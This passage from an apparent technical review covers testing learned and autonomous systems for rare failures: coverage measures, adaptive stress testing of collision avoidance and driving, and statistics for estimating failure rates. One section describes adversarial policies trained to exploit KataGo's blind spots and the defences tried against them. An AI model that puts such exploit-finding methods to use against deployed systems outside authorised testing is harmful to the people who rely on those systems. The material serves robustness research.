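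Defenders of coverage have mostly responded by proposing better measures, and surprise coverage has some support. In 2024, Yan and colleagues compared test sets of equal size containing different shares of adversarial images. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, while measures based on neuron outputs did not. Wang and colleagues found in the same year that surprise coverage was also a better indicator of natural errors. But neuron coverage was better at tracking the number of different classes in a test set, at least when there were few classes. The measures seem to capture different things, and none of the early ones tracks both errors and the number of classes well.

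NLC, the measure from 2023 discussed earlier, avoids thresholds and instead measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary, and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* shows that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. NLC handles this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed it by up to 10.4%. The network's last layer also contributed more than 89% of the total, so the rest of the network had little effect on the score.

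The same critique contains a more fundamental defence of coverage, which is that coverage is separate from the power to reveal faults. A test set of only difficult cases might find many failures while leaving most of the network's ordinary behaviour untested. On this view, it is a mistake to judge coverage by whether adversarial images score higher than ordinary ones. The argument is fair, but accepting it means giving up the claim that made coverage attractive for finding rare failures.

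Some testers now rank inputs by the network's own uncertainty. One such measure, DeepGini, is

1 − Σ pᵢ²,

which is 0.5 when the network is evenly split between two classes and about 0.02 when it is 99% confident in one of them. Guo and colleagues cite a comparison by Weiss and colleagues in which DeepGini did better overall than coverage at choosing tests. Wang and colleagues, however, found that surprise coverage was better still. For rare inputs, uncertainty has an obvious drawback, because a confident wrong answer comes at the bottom of the list. The random dots that the network labelled "lorry" with 99.9% confidence would be among the last images anyone checked.

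As of 2025 and 2026, the evidence is fairly discouraging for neuron coverage and unsettled for its successors. Guo and colleagues count 19 empirical studies and find no agreed way to evaluate these measures. They call the weak link between structural coverage and the aims of testing a central open problem. The evidence is also narrow, since 64 of their 89 studies used the same dataset of handwritten digits, and few looked at policies trained by reinforcement learning. For such policies, Shi and colleagues obtained a more promising result by measuring which states the policy had visited, rather than the coverage of its neurons. Sequences that covered more states tended to earn lower rewards, so choosing them helped to find errors.

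### How many generated inputs are valid?

A failure on a generated input matters only if the input could occur and the expected answer is still right. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined both conditions using five generators, three classification tasks, two automated validators and 220 human assessors. An input is invalid if nobody can recognise it as belonging to the task, such as a digit distorted into scribble. Even a valid input may no longer match its original label. If a generator changes a 4 so much that people read it as a 9, a network that answers "9" is right, but the tool will record a failure.

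The automated validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, though some of these no longer matched their expected label. The validators agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time. If both percentages described the same inputs, the humans must have found between 6% and 38% of them invalid. The figure would be 6% if the humans accepted every input the validators rejected, and 38% if every disagreement was about an input the validators accepted. Even 6% would undermine a claim about rare failures. Of 1,000 reported failures, 60 to 380 could be ones that no real input would cause, not counting any that result from wrong labels.

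Guo and colleagues note that the automated validators struggled with complex images and with valid but atypical inputs. Most rare inputs are atypical, so a strict validator may discard the ones a tester wants, while a lenient one will accept scribbles. Human judges can help with digits and road scenes, but few people could judge whether an unusual radar return is realistic.

### Generated scenes and recorded ones

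Altering existing images is also limited because it changes how a scene looks but seldom what it contains. Darkening or blurring a picture of an empty road, for example, cannot put a white trailer across it. Generative models, which learn from a collection of images how to produce new ones, can in principle create such a scene. They can also vary it by making the trailer nearer, dirtier or half hidden by a bridge. Arranging these variations on a real road would be slow and dangerous.

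However, the model learns from recorded data, so it has the same gaps as the network under test. If its training data contains ten trailers in a million images, it has had little chance to learn how sunlight reflects off their sides, and it may generate trailers with the wrong glare. If glare is what triggers the failure, the network might fail on the generated trailers but handle real ones, or the reverse.

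Recorded cases are realistic, and investigators often know what the system did and what happened next. But they are scarce and over-represent events serious enough to report. They also come from older versions of the system, and developers have probably fixed those failures since.

Researchers seldom check generated rare scenes against recorded ones. Among the ways of evaluating generators that Guo and colleagues list, the closest to such a check is the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the averages and overall spread of features in a set of generated images with those in a set of real ones. Ten badly drawn trailers in a million images would barely change it. Researchers could test the generator more directly by keeping some recorded rare cases out of its training data, using it to generate scenes of the same description, and running the network on both sets. If the network fails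 on 30% of the recorded scenes and 5% of the generated ones, the generator is missing whatever makes the real scenes difficult. With only ten recorded scenes, 30% would be just three failures, so the check could expose a very poor generator but could not show that a good one is accurate.

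## Searching simulations for likely failures

Testers can check a classifier one image at a time, but they have to run a system that controls a car or an aircraft through whole sequences of events, because each action changes what the system observes next. Suppose a sensor places a pedestrian half a metre too far away, so the car brakes a little late. If the next reading is correct, the car brakes harder and stops in time. If that reading is also wrong and the pedestrian speeds up, the car may not have room to stop. None of these three disturbances is unusual, and the car would pass a test of any one of them alone.

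There are too many possible sequences of disturbances to test them all. With three possible disturbances at each step and ten steps a second, five seconds of driving allow 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, sequences. Random simulation samples from these, but nearly all of its runs end without a failure. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a search program that learns which sequences make the system fail and looks for the most probable ones.

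### The most likely path to a failure

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, start with a simulator, a probability for every disturbance, and a definition of failure. A disturbance is anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind, an error in a sensor or another driver's turn. If the simulator is in state s_t at time t, the disturbance x_t has probability p(x_t | s_t). The search has to

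maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T),

subject to the run ending in E, the set of failure states.

The probability of a failure matters because a tester can almost always contrive one. For example, a simulated oncoming car can swerve across the centre line too late for any driving system to avoid it.

Suppose a collision can be caused either by three disturbances in a row, each with probability 0.1, or by a single disturbance with probability 0.0001. If the two runs are otherwise equally likely, the run with three disturbances is ten times as likely as the other, because 0.1³ = 0.001. The search should therefore return that run, although an engineer looking for one dramatic event could easily overlook three ordinary disturbances.

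Lee and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls the environment and the system under test keeps its usual policy. The learner's reward is

- log p(x | s) at every ordinary step,
- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in a failure,
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

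Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one receives the highest reward. In the example, the three disturbances together reduce the reward by 6.9, and the single one reduces it by 9.2. The miss distance gives the learner a quantity to improve before it has found any failure.

The penalty for not failing has to be large. If R_E is zero and d is in metres, an uneventful run in which the car passes 5 metres from the pedestrian scores about −5, which is higher than the collision's −6.9, so the search would return the near miss instead of the collision. A later driving study, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019), set the penalty at 10,000 plus 1,000 times the distance.

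Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. This bound applies to each path separately, so the method needs further work before it can yield a failure rate. For example, a thousand slightly different paths with a probability of 0.0001 each are together a hundred times as likely as one path with a probability of 0.001.

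### Searching with random seeds

The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied its collision-avoidance prototype as a compiled program, so Lee and colleagues could not read or set its internal state. Instead, they controlled the simulator's random numbers. A computer generates these from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. At each step, the search chooses a seed rather than choosing a disturbance directly. To return to an earlier state, it restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led there.

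They used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the choices it has tried. Each round goes as follows.

1. Start at the beginning and, at each state already in the tree, either add a new random seed or pick the known seed x with the highest value of Q(s, x) + c √(log N(s) / N(s, x)).
2. On reaching a state that is not in the tree, add it.
3. Finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update the averages for every choice along the path.

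Q(s, x) is the average total reward that followed from choosing seed x in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, x) is the number of times the search chose x there. The square root is large for seeds the search has seldom tried, which keeps the search from abandoning them too early. A limit on new seeds makes the search return to old ones often enough to estimate their average total reward. With the settings Lee and colleagues used, a state has about 25 seeds after 100 visits.

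Using seeds makes the method easy to attach to an existing simulator but makes the search cruder. Consecutive seeds, such as 41 and 42, produce unrelated disturbances, so the search cannot take a promising gust of wind and make it slightly stronger.

### Near collisions in the air

Lee and colleagues tested a development version of ACAS Xa, the variant for crewed aircraft. This was the original software, not a neural network trained to imitate it, but the search would work the same way on either. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, whose probabilities came from a statistical model of US radar data. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system's advisories, five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one.

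The search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft. Plain random simulation of the same kind of encounter, given equal computing time on the same laptop, found none. Lee and colleagues chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the search then made those encounters more dangerous, so the 18% is not a failure rate. They cite a conventional simulation study of 75 million encounters in which ACAS Xa had a near collision in about 3.6 of every 10,000, compared with 4.4 for the older TCAS II.

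Most of the failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft were turning towards each other when the system told the first pilot to climb. The instruction was sensible when the system issued it, but the pilot took five seconds to respond, and the aircraft crossed in altitude during that time. The first aircraft was then below the other and climbed towards it. The system reversed its advice, but a second delay in responding left too little time to avoid the other aircraft.

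The search's most useful discovery came from encounters with three aircraft, where it found near collisions from 25 of 100 starts. The systems on different aircraft coordinate in pairs so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and the system told all of them to keep the same vertical speed. They then converged horizontally without separating vertically. When Lee and colleagues reported this, the development team already knew of the problem, and the teams behind both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

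Lee and colleagues report a probability density for each failure, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing case. Because the disturbances are continuous, any exact sequence is vanishingly unlikely, and the density depends on the units and the number of steps. It therefore does not give the fraction of encounters that will end in that failure. Densities can help rank similar failures from the same simulator, but comparing the density of a two-aircraft run with that of a three-aircraft run would be meaningless.

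### Failures in one system but not in another

An engineer who has changed a system often wants to know what the change made worse. Lee and colleagues run two simulators side by side, one with the system under test and one with a baseline, and give both the same seeds. The aircraft meet the same disturbances until the two systems give different advice. The total reward is

(R_E if the tested system fails, otherwise −d₁) − (R_E if the baseline fails, otherwise −d₂) + the log probabilities of both runs.

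The learner's reward is therefore highest when the tested system fails while the baseline keeps the aircraft well apart. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each.

| System tested | Baseline | Paths with a near collision | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xa | TCAS II | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS II | ACAS Xa | 39 | 22 |

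They emphasise that TCAS had 39% more failing paths. The number of starting positions that led to failures is a better guide, because ten paths from the same start may be nearly identical. The difference in that number is more than twofold. Neither comparison measures risk, but both show a difference in the same direction as the conventional simulations.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. ACAS Xa alerts later than TCAS in some encounters, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its advice just as the aircraft crossed in altitude. In one run, the aircraft crossed three times because each response came too late.

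The same comparison would suit a learned policy after retraining. An updated driving network may perform better on average but fail in situations that the old one handled. Using the old network as the baseline focuses the search on these failures.

### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Koren and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car followed a simple hand-written rule that accounted only for pedestrians already in the road. The search controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensor readings. The researchers compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network takes the state of the simulation as input and outputs an average disturbance and a spread. Training can adjust the average and spread gradually, which avoids the problem with unrelated seeds.

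| Scenario | Steps reported for tree search | Steps in an average single tree search | Steps for deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, close to the road | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, farther away | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search, but by their figures it needed about 43% as many in the second scenario. They also multiplied the average number of steps for tree search by 100, to represent the number of runs needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, deep reinforcement learning needed about a sixth and a sixteenth as many steps as tree search in the first and third scenarios, but 43 times as many in the second, where a pedestrian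 who kept walking was likely to be hit.

A stronger argument for deep reinforcement learning is that, in all three scenarios, it found a collision that required less unusual behaviour than the one tree search found. Tree search had difficulty reducing the sensor errors to zero even where they contributed nothing, and these small errors added up over a run. When Koren and colleagues removed the errors from the calculation, the gap narrowed, but deep reinforcement learning still did better.

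Each of these searches starts from one fixed situation. A car 30 metres from the crossing may fail differently from one at 40 metres. Covering every combination of five starting variables with four values each would take 1,024 separate searches. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) instead train a single network that receives the starting situation as an input. Similar situations tend to call for similar disturbances, so what the network learns from one helps with others. The network also keeps a record of past disturbances and no longer needs access to the simulator's state.

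### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Koren and colleagues defined every collision as a failure, so their search returned collisions that were the pedestrian's fault. This happened in two of their three scenarios, and an engineer could learn nothing from those collisions about how to improve the car.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, address this problem and a second one, which is that the search tends to find the same failure again and again. For the first, they count a collision only if the car broke the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of proper driving. One of these rules sets a minimum distance between a car travelling at speed v₁ and a slower or faster car ahead at v₂:

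d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v₂² / (2b_max), or zero if this is negative.

Here ρ is the response time, a is the hardest acceleration the rules allow, b_min is the braking they require of the car behind, and b_max is the hardest braking possible for the car ahead. A driver who is too close must respond properly, usually by braking at least as hard as b_min. If the car responds properly and a pedestrian still runs into it, the search does not count the collision as a failure.

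With the original reward, most of the collisions that the search found were not the car's fault. With the RSS reward, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these collisions, sensor errors caused the car to not stop at all for a pedestrian in front of it.

The rule depends on assumptions that an engineer has to justify. Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. For a car travelling at 12.5 metres per second behind one travelling at 11.1, this gives a minimum distance of 2.4 metres. With a response time of one second, the minimum would be about 17 metres, and the rule would classify a following distance of 10 metres as dangerous instead of proper.

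To stop the search from repeating itself, they add a bonus for failures in which the vehicles and pedestrians follow different paths from those in earlier failures. They divide each path into n segments, find the centre c of each, and average the distances between corresponding centres:

D = (1/n) Σ ‖c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢ‖.

They tested this with two cars and two pedestrians, asking the search for 25 failures each time.

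| Type of failure | Original reward | With the bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a car that could not avoid it | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

With the bonus, the search found two weaknesses that the original search had missed, but 15 of the 25 failures were still useless to the engineer. The bonus is based on where things moved rather than why the system failed, so two failures with the same cause can count as different. Corso and colleagues left combining the two remedies to future work.

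For some systems, nobody can supply the probabilities. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to drive on a simulated motorway. The search controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each of which could change lanes left or right, accelerate, brake or do nothing. There are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations of these actions at every step, and the drivers' choices depend on one another. People labelled situations as dangerous or safe, a second network learned to predict their labels, and the search was rewarded for situations that this second network rated as dangerous.

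In one of the two starting situations, the median share of each run that broke the RSS rules rose from 21% with a simpler distance-based reward to 32%. This is reasonable evidence of an improvement, because the search was not optimising for RSS. A reward based on the driving network's estimates of how much its choice of action mattered made little difference. But the search no longer takes probability into account, so it may return failures that are very dangerous but almost never happen.

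### Opponents that learn to provoke mistakes

When someone wants the system to fail, the probability of each disturbance doesn't matter. Games are useful for studying this because the opponent can choose any legal move. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and capture a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The best Go programs have been stronger than any human for years.

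In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, but each attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While planning, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. They started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

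The first attacker in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's computing budget. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After a hand-written rule blocked this tactic, repeating the training produced a second attacker that exploits a deeper weakness. It lets KataGo form a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time, although an amateur can easily learn to do so.

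The attackers play Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Human experts have copied the ring strategy and beaten several top programs with it. KataGo's high average strength was therefore no evidence of how it would play in an unusual position. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of these attacks, estimates that ring positions made up much less than a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games, too few for the network to learn a general way of handling them. As with rare road scenes in a training set, mistakes on these positions barely affected the average error that training minimises.

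In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developer was already using the first, which starts a small share of training games from ring positions. For the second, the researchers trained a version of KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built another program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. In the table, "positions searched" is the number of visits KataGo's search makes to possible future positions before each move.

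| Program attacked | Attack | Positions searched | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on ring positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more such positions | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
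| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. But three of the seven win rates against defended programs are still above 70%, and the separately trained attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing used by the program it beat. Changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, which makes training by self-play a more likely cause.

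In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that this rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions and similar shapes are usually harmless. The network received the necessary information as input but hardly ever needed it during training.

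Retesting a system only on failures that its developers already know about can be misleading. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat the original ring attacker in 94.1% of games, even without search. A test using only that attacker would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved, but a retrained attacker won 47% of its games against the same network with search. A tester who has repaired a policy therefore needs to train a new attacker against the repaired version and report how much computing the attacker used, because a failed attack that used little computing is weak evidence that the repair worked.

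Tseng and colleagues suggest training a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several such methods on two-player games. Almost all the resulting policies were harder to exploit than a policy trained alone, but a newly trained opponent eventually beat each of them more than half the time. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that simply retraining against a fixed set of attackers gave poor protection in the computer game StarCraft II. The most recent KataGo network with a known published attack appears to be from May 2024, so it is unclear how well current networks would resist attack.

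### From the simulator to the world

A simulator for cars or aircraft can produce failures that could not happen in reality, and it can leave out the conditions that cause real ones. Go programs avoid this problem because they play by the same rules in testing as in real games, so a weakness found in testing also exists in real games.

The collision-avoidance tests could have overstated the likelihood of some failures and missed others. Some of the failures found involved a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues expect these to be even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an early warning of nearby traffic that the simulator did not include. The simulator also left out sensor noise and pilots who ignore advisories or take longer than usual to respond, so even a longer search could not have found failures that depended on these conditions.

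Even when the simulator can produce the right events, the search uses their estimated probabilities to select which failures to report. Suppose engineers model a distance sensor's errors as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and a failure requires an error of 0.4 metres. If the true standard deviation is 0.2 metres, such an error is about 200 times as likely as the model implies. If the failure requires three such errors in a row, the factor is about 8 million. Rare failures depend on large disturbances, for which engineers have the least data, so small mistakes in the model can change which failure looks most likely.

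Treating disturbances as independent from one moment to the next causes a similar problem. If glare has a probability of 0.1 at each step, ten steps of glare have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, and the search will avoid them. But a low sun can easily blind a camera for ten steps, so the true probability might be 0.05. Making the sun's position part of the simulator's state fixes this, but only if someone has thought to include it. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer likewise say that the method needs accurate models of everyone and everything involved.

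The conflict between three aircraft has the best support from outside the simulator, because the developers had found it independently. It arose from the logic of the coordination messages and depended little on how aircraft fly. Failures of this kind are more likely to carry over to the real system than ones that depend on exact timing. Lee, Koren, Corso, Du and their colleagues found all their failures in simulation and did not try to reproduce them with real vehicles.

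For a car, a tester could repeat the sequence on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian. A car at 11 metres per second that arrives a tenth of a second late is 1.1 metres from where it was in the simulation, which may be enough to turn a collision into a near miss. One successful stop on the track would therefore not prove that the simulated failure was false. It makes sense to repeat the run in the simulator first, with slightly different speeds, delays and positions. If 90 of 100 variations still end in a collision, the tester has a good chance of reproducing it on the track. If only two do, the failure may depend on a coincidence too exact for anyone to reproduce there.

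## Estimating how often rare failures occur

A search that finds a crash proves that the system can fail, but an operator or a regulator also needs to know how often it will. The obvious way to find out is to run the system many times under realistic conditions and count the failures. When failures are rare, the count is usually zero, and the tester has to work out how high the failure rate could still be.

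### What a clean record shows

Suppose each test has the same probability r of failure, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so reaching one in a million takes about 4.7 million tests.

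The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that this system's failure rate is below the bound.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock treat this as a minimum, because a real fleet will have some fatal crashes. To measure a fatality rate λ to within 20%, the fleet needs

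n = (1.96 / 0.2)² / λ

miles, where 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. At the human rate, that is 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, though not without serious crashes. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places, a 95% reduction that leaves about three. The comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give a fatality rate to compare with the human one. It is still strong evidence about serious crashes in general, because human drivers would have had nearly 60 of them over that distance, but only about three deaths at the national rate.

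The formula also assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same during the test. The reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), makes this point about safety arguments based on miles driven. Strictly speaking, the count of clean tests therefore restarts from zero whenever developers retrain a neural network, unless they have another reason to believe the new version is no worse.

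### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Civil aircraft must meet a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems.

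In the same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or about 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

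Developers can try to predict a program's final reliability from how quickly debugging improves it. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

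Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of them fail together in about

3r² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

of runs. At one run per second, that is about one failure in 100 million hours. But if the versions tend to fail on the same inputs, the rate could be as high as one in 100 hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are simply harder than others, so an input that defeats one team is more likely to defeat the next. Neural networks that share training data have the same problem, as described earlier.

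Testing cannot show that versions fail independently at the required level either. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will probably not reveal a joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the question from the point of view of an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should believe that

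P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After we have observed a system run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run another 9,000 is 10%. To have a 50% chance of another billion hours without failure, we must already have observed a billion.

Other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar products, can help, but Littlewood and Strigini find that it helps less than people expect. If a method has succeeded on all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, far from the certainty needed to claim one failure in a billion hours.

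*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but states that this testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. Operators of autonomous vehicles commonly start with a small fleet and expand it if there are no surprises, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025). This fits Littlewood and Strigini's formula, since each period without failures supports a claim about a similar period to come, but the public shares the risk while operators gather the evidence.

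### The cost of plain sampling

Simulators can run faster than real time and in parallel, although Butler and Finelli mostly assumed that a test takes as long as real operation. Ten thousand computers, each running a simulation 1,000 times faster than real time, would complete 10¹⁰ simulated hours in about six weeks. A simulator that produces realistic camera images for a neural network is usually far slower, so the number of runs still matters.

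The plain method draws situations at random with their real frequencies and divides the number of failures by the number of runs, N. Its relative standard error is

√((1 − r) / (rN)) ≈ 1/√(rN).

If a system fails at rate r, N runs produce rN failures on average. Estimating r with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means 10⁸ runs for a system that fails once in a million. At ten seconds each, these runs would take one computer about 32 years, and nearly all of them would finish without a failure.

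### Importance sampling

Importance sampling deliberately tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, and then gives each failure less weight to correct for this. The estimate is

r̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) c(xᵢ), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

Here xᵢ is the situation in test i, and c(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. A situation x has real probability p(x), and the tester chooses it with probability q(x). The weight w(x) is below 1 for situations that the tester has made more common.

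If a car meets strong glare in one scene out of 1,000 and crashes in 20% of those scenes, its true failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. A tester who doesn't know this rate but suspects that glare causes crashes might include it in half of 1,000 simulated scenes.

| Scene | Real frequency | Frequency in the test | Weight | Tests | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 100 |
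| No glare | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimate is (100 × 0.002) / 1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate. Its standard error is just under 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 550,000 runs to reach the same precision, and in 1,000 runs it would most likely find no crashes.

In theory, the best q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every weight would then be the same, and a single run would give the exact answer. But to construct this q, the tester would already need to know every failure and its probability. Practical methods approximate it, and their estimates go wrong when the approximation misses some failures.

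### Failures that the sampler misses

Suppose the car in the example also crashes in one of every 10,000 scenes without glare, perhaps when a lorry is lying on its side across the road. The true failure rate is then about 0.0003. The 500 tests without glare have a 5% chance of including such a crash. In the other 95% of cases, the tester gets the results in the table and reports a rate of 0.0002 with a standard error of 10%, although the true rate is one and a half times as high.

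If the sample does include one of these crashes, its weight of 1.998 raises the estimate by about 0.002, to 0.0022. The method is still correct on average over many experiments, but nearly every individual experiment gives a misleading answer. If the tester had never chosen scenes with overturned lorries, so that q(x) was zero for them, even the average would be wrong.

The tester calculates the error bar from the failures in the sample, so it doesn't account for failures the sample missed. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can produce extremely large weights or make the estimate collapse.

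A simple check is to apply the 3/n rule separately to the situations that the sampler seldom chose. In the example, the 500 tests without glare produced no failures, so the failure rate in those scenes could still be as high as 0.6%, which is 30 times the total rate of 0.0002 that the tester was about to report. That estimate is therefore very weak evidence about failures in scenes without glare, although it is good evidence about failures in glare.

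### Splitting

Splitting avoids having to choose the dangerous situations in advance. It divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, each of which brings the system closer to failure. If F is the failure and L₁ to L₅ are the stages on the way to it, then

P(F) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(F | L₅).

If a failure takes six stages to reach, and each stage has a probability of 0.1 given that the previous one was reached, the probability of the failure is 10⁻⁶. For a car approaching a pedestrian, the stages might be gaps of 5, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 metres, followed by contact.

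1. Run 1,000 simulations and keep those in which the gap falls below 5 metres. Suppose there are 100.
2. Go back to the moment when each of these crossed the 5-metre line, and make ten copies of the simulation at that point.
3. Continue every copy with new random numbers, and keep those that get below 3 metres.
4. Repeat for each later stage, and multiply the six fractions together.

This takes 6,000 partial runs. If the stages were independent, each would contribute a relative variance of 0.9/100, or 0.009, and the overall standard error would be √(6 × 0.009), or 23%. Reducing it to 10% would take about 32,000 runs, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The real error is somewhat larger, because copies of the same run resemble one another.

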